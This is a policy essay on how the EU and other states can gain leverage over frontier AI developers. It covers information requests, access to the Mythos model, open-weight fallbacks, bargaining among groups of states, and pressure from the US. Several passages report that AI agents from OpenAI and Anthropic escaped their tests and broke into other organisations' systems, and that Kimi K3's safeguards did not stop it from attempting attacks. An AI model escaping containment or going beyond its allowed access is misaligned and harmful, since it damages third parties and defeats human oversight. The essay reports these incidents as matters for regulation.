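1. Ask a developer for documents and other information, under Article 91.
2. Evaluate the model itself, under Article 92, if the information isn't enough.
3. Order the developer to correct a problem.
4. Restrict the model's availability in the EU, in serious cases.

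The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, including for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly. For a company with sales of €50 billion, 3 percent would be €1.5 billion. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how developers must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission must protect their confidential information (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). On paper, the Commission can therefore demand the kind of access that AISI has to request.

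The AI Office has few people to use these powers. In June it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI had about 100 staff. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaigners and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, such as those about how much computing power a company used.

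### Did the law get better answers?

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th. In one set, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

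The second set shows how a law can encourage private talks, because a company could avoid a formal request by talking to the office first. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave a similar reason for leaving some developers out of the first set, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). But in November she said all the main companies had received a request.

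The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison of what it got with and without its powers. By 31 July, both companies had briefed it on the incidents in which their agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems (The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

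By 9 November every company had answered the Commission's August requests, but the Commission still didn't know enough. On 6 November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission sometimes learned of cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

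The law has therefore got the Commission replies from everyone and put it in a strong position to ask again. Canada's AI minister, who learned from a magazine how much OpenAI hadn't told him about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, had no comparable power. It is much less clear that the replies to the Commission were better than the voluntary ones. The Commission could settle this by saying how many incidents the companies disclosed only after a formal request. A fine can't make a company report what it hasn't noticed, and Virkkunen suspected that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models, which may reveal some of what the developers miss or leave out.

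The Commission may soon open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said it planned to do so that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority, but Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU has the least power over what happens inside laboratories before a release, which is what most worries AISI's directors. A developer that expects to win this argument in court also has less reason to settle in private.

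### Did the law delay access to Mythos?

Britain has no frontier AI law, yet AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got its first Mythos model in September. This may be because a developer would rather show a powerful hacking tool to a friendly tester than to an organisation that works alongside a regulator.

OpenAI's behaviour counts against this explanation. It faced the same law, but by 11 May it had offered the Commission access to its new model without being pressed. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed access in detail, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*.

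The talks moved faster after Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May. On 1 June the Commission confirmed that it had held "several productive meetings" with Anthropic (CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*). Anthropic had offered ENISA the model, but the two sides hadn't settled the terms. They had yet to agree how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used Mythos on them, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which relays the Financial Times. This issue is difficult for any government that wants to use a foreign company's model to find weaknesses in its own defences.

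Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission. Washington reportedly opposed sharing Mythos with any foreign government, so the Commission had to negotiate with US officials too (Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*). The American export order of 12 June then took Anthropic's strongest models off the market for nearly three weeks.

By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)), three months after selected partners received it (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). ENISA still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, but neither did AISI.

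The need for American permission and the unsettled terms explain the delay better than the AI Act does. It is less clear whether the Act eventually helped. In June Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory from August where necessary, and ENISA got Mythos 5 five weeks after the Commission's powers under the Act began. But Washington had also lifted its export controls in the meantime. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) links ENISA's tests to the AI Act, but also quotes a Commission spokesman crediting "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. There is no public sign that the Commission used its power to demand a model.

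Critics of strict rules worry more broadly that developers will release models later in places that demand more. Schwab and colleagues describe two relevant views. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. In that case it has little reason to delay the model in Europe, but Europe's rules also do little for people elsewhere. But according to Iradukunda, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so a company that signs the code will probably follow it worldwide. Changing a model also takes longer than paperwork, so the rules that protect people in other countries are also the most likely to delay a release.

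### What other states have enacted

Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Britain repeatedly put off AI legislation while publishing a plan for AI's opportunities. Britain has often seen models earlier than the EU has, but it had no legal way to object when this early access stopped in September. The EU can demand explanations, but it usually gets them after something has gone wrong.

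Most other states have less than either. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules in four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision in three or more areas, but only five had more than one in each of the four. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and most of the responsible bodies got their mandates before it existed. The bans cover what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so officials usually have to wait until somebody causes harm.

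Some of the strictest draft rules in the survey come from countries with little leverage over developers, such as Kenya and Nigeria. Brazil and Chile are also legislating ahead of several G7 members. A developer would lose far less by leaving the Kenyan market than the European one, so the same law would be a much weaker threat in Kenya.

Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks these states can't do much to constrain frontier developers through domestic law and should govern how people use AI instead. Such rules can also support a private request. A financial regulator could bar banks from using a model for important tasks until its developer agreed to report incidents. The developer would lose customers, and the regulator wouldn't need power over a laboratory in California. The banks would suffer too, so the threat is credible only if they have an alternative.

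### Contracts, local hardware and open weights

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states combine several safeguards against losing access to a model. These include guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, open-weight models and shared regional capacity.

A ministry can ask for a guarantee in its contract, such as a year's notice before the developer withdraws a model and compensation if it breaks that promise. The ministry would probably pay more, but it could then press the developer on safety with less fear that the developer would retaliate by cutting off the service. But no contract can oblige an American company to break American law. A guarantee from the US government would be more useful, but Washington would want something in return and a later administration could cancel it.

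A copy of a closed model on the government's own servers gives stronger protection. Anthropic couldn't switch off the version of Claude that the Pentagon had installed, even during their dispute. A foreign government would first have to persuade the developer to hand over a copy despite the risk that someone steals the weights, and it might also need American permission. It could then keep using the copy, although the model would fall behind without updates.

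Governments can run open-weight models without anyone's permission. The strongest one that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss is the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 16 recent Nvidia chips. Their paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, so the hardware for one copy would cost roughly $500,000 to $800,000. A thousand chips would cost $30 million to $50 million and could run about 60 copies. Most rich countries could afford that, although they would also need staff to run and secure the service.

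K3 is a much better fallback than a government could have had a few months earlier. It scored 32 percent on a test of writing code to exploit browser weaknesses, while the best previous open-weight model scored 24 percent. This was one test of 41 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. K3 is still well behind the best closed models at the hardest cyber tasks.

Shared regional capacity would take much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If several states paid for a project at today's frontier and finished it in two years, the leading developers would by then be spending 4 to 12 times as much. The states would get a useful model, but it would not match the leading ones.

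| Fallback | Main cost | Ready within a year? | Works if the developer withdraws? | Works if Washington blocks access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity clause in a contract | A higher price | Yes, for new contracts | Mostly | No |
| American guarantee of access | Concessions to Washington | Uncertain | Only if it binds the developer | Until Washington changes its mind |
| Closed model on the state's own servers | Hardware, security and the developer's consent | Possibly | Yes, without updates | Yes, once installed |
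| Open-weight model on the state's own servers | About $30 million to $50 million for 1,000 chips, plus staff | Yes, if chips are available | Yes, for routine work | Yes, for routine work |
| Regional frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | No | Yes, if it keeps up | Yes, if the group can still buy chips |

Of a government's options, running an open-weight model on domestic servers would probably change a bargain most within a year. The lost sales would hardly matter to the developer, but ministers could hold out longer if offices and hospitals kept working. The open-weight model would help much less in a dispute over a model that cyber defenders need.

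Switching could also make people less safe. AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and its maker, Moonshot AI, warns that it may make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear. If a government demanded stronger safeguards from Anthropic while threatening to move to K3, Anthropic might reasonably doubt the threat. Using a Chinese model could also strain relations with Washington.

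Woodward and Rogoyski answer that much of the near-term danger comes from how people deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems. A ministry could use K3 to summarise letters on servers with no internet connection. Criminals can download the weights whatever the ministry does. This answer is good for routine office work but weak for AI agents that need access to the internet and to important systems. No state is known to have switched models during a dispute over safety, so nobody knows how well switching would work.

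### Why states accept separate deals

States could have more influence over a developer if they acted together, but the developer can try to divide them. Suppose four states ask for a month of testing before each release, which would cost the developer 20 units. The developer would lose 6 units for each state that refused to buy the model. If all four threaten to refuse, it could lose 24, so it agrees to the testing. If one state drops out, it could lose only 18, so it would turn down the other three.

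Each state gains 10 if the demand succeeds, but loses 4 by going without the model during the dispute, which leaves 6. Before the dispute starts, the developer can offer one state a separate deal worth 7, such as a research centre. The state that accepts is better off by 1, but the other three can no longer win, so they drop the demand without a boycott and get nothing instead of 6 each. If the deal also costs the developer 7, the developer saves 13 by avoiding the tests. Since no state wants to be left with nothing, each has a reason to settle before the others do.

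A fifth member makes the group stronger but also creates a temptation to free-ride. Four states are enough to win, so the fifth can keep buying the model while the others do the work. It still benefits from the tests, because they make the model safer in every country.

The group can protect itself with a rule that the developer must offer all members whatever it offers one. Breaking up the original group would then cost the developer 28, so it would do better to accept the tests, which would cost it 20. The states could write this rule into their contracts. The rule fails if the developer can offer something that governments value but that is cheap to provide. Early access to a model may be one example, and a developer could offer it to all four states in exchange for dropping the demand for tests.

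A shared authority can hold a group of states together more firmly. Because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a developer can't escape them through a deal with France or Germany. But the member states had to agree on the law first, and they nearly failed to. In 2022 France proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Kraus connects France's change of position to Mistral, a French developer founded between those dates with a former minister among its co-founders. A domestic supplier can therefore improve one state's position but weaken the group, since that state now has a company of its own to protect.

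### What states have done together

Shared testing is the form of cooperation states have tried most. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and the EU joined Britain and the United States in a network of AI institutes in 2024, and several of them have tested models together. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 one week after Moonshot AI announced the model. Sharing saves scarce experts from repeating each other's work. It also makes it harder for a developer to tell two governments different things about a flaw, because they can compare its answers. A developer may also prefer one thorough test to five separate ones.

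K3 was probably an easy case, because its maker was Chinese and neither government had a partnership with it to lose. Testing an unreleased American model together would need the developer's consent and perhaps the US government's. A developer might also give AISI less information if it expected AISI to pass everything on to the Commission, which could use the information to fine the developer. The institutes could reduce this problem by sharing test methods and the severity of flaws, but not the company's confidential documents.

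Governments would put more pressure on developers if they agreed on common purchasing terms. Several could, for example, buy models only from companies that report break-ins to the victims within 48 hours. No group of dependent states is known to buy frontier models on such terms. Their ministries buy at different times, and any one ministry may need a particular model urgently. The governments could start with a short list of clauses for new contracts, which would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to cancel a service.

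Coordinated demands are still mostly proposals. Canada has suggested an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Virkkunen said the EU was seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk, citing the Financial Times, Brussels hoped for more progress after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026.

A Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite argues that real coordination will come only after a crisis that crosses borders, because private companies hold the data on what models can do and rivalry between states prevents binding agreements. The escapes of 2026 crossed borders and affected many organisations, but they did limited harm. If the study is right, they may be enough to persuade states to share incident reports, but probably not to give up separate deals.

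### How Washington could respond

The US government can punish a dependent state in ways that have nothing to do with AI. In February 2025 Trump signed an order threatening tariffs and other measures against countries whose digital rules harm American companies. His administration also lobbied against carrying out the AI Act, and Kraus thought that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington might avoid AI policies it disliked. Farmers and carmakers would pay for a tariff and would press their own government to back down.

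This threat hasn't stopped the Commission from using its powers. It sent its requests in August, followed them up in November and was reportedly preparing formal proceedings in December. Bloomberg described a clash with Washington as a risk of those proceedings. But asking questions is a mild use of the law. A large fine or a ban on an American model would be a much better test of whether the EU is willing to risk that clash.

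A state can lower the risk by asking for things the US government also wants. In October Washington told developers to report security incidents involving their models, so a similar Australian or European duty would be hard to present as an attack on American companies. This doesn't help with requests Washington opposes, such as a request to give foreign testers a model before American testers have finished with it.

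Acting as a group also gives some protection. The EU can answer American tariffs with its own, while Canada or Britain would suffer more from a trade dispute than the United States would. But Washington, like a developer, can divide a group by sparing the first member that drops the demand. States planning a joint request should therefore agree beforehand on how to help a member that the United States singles out, for example by compensating its exporters.
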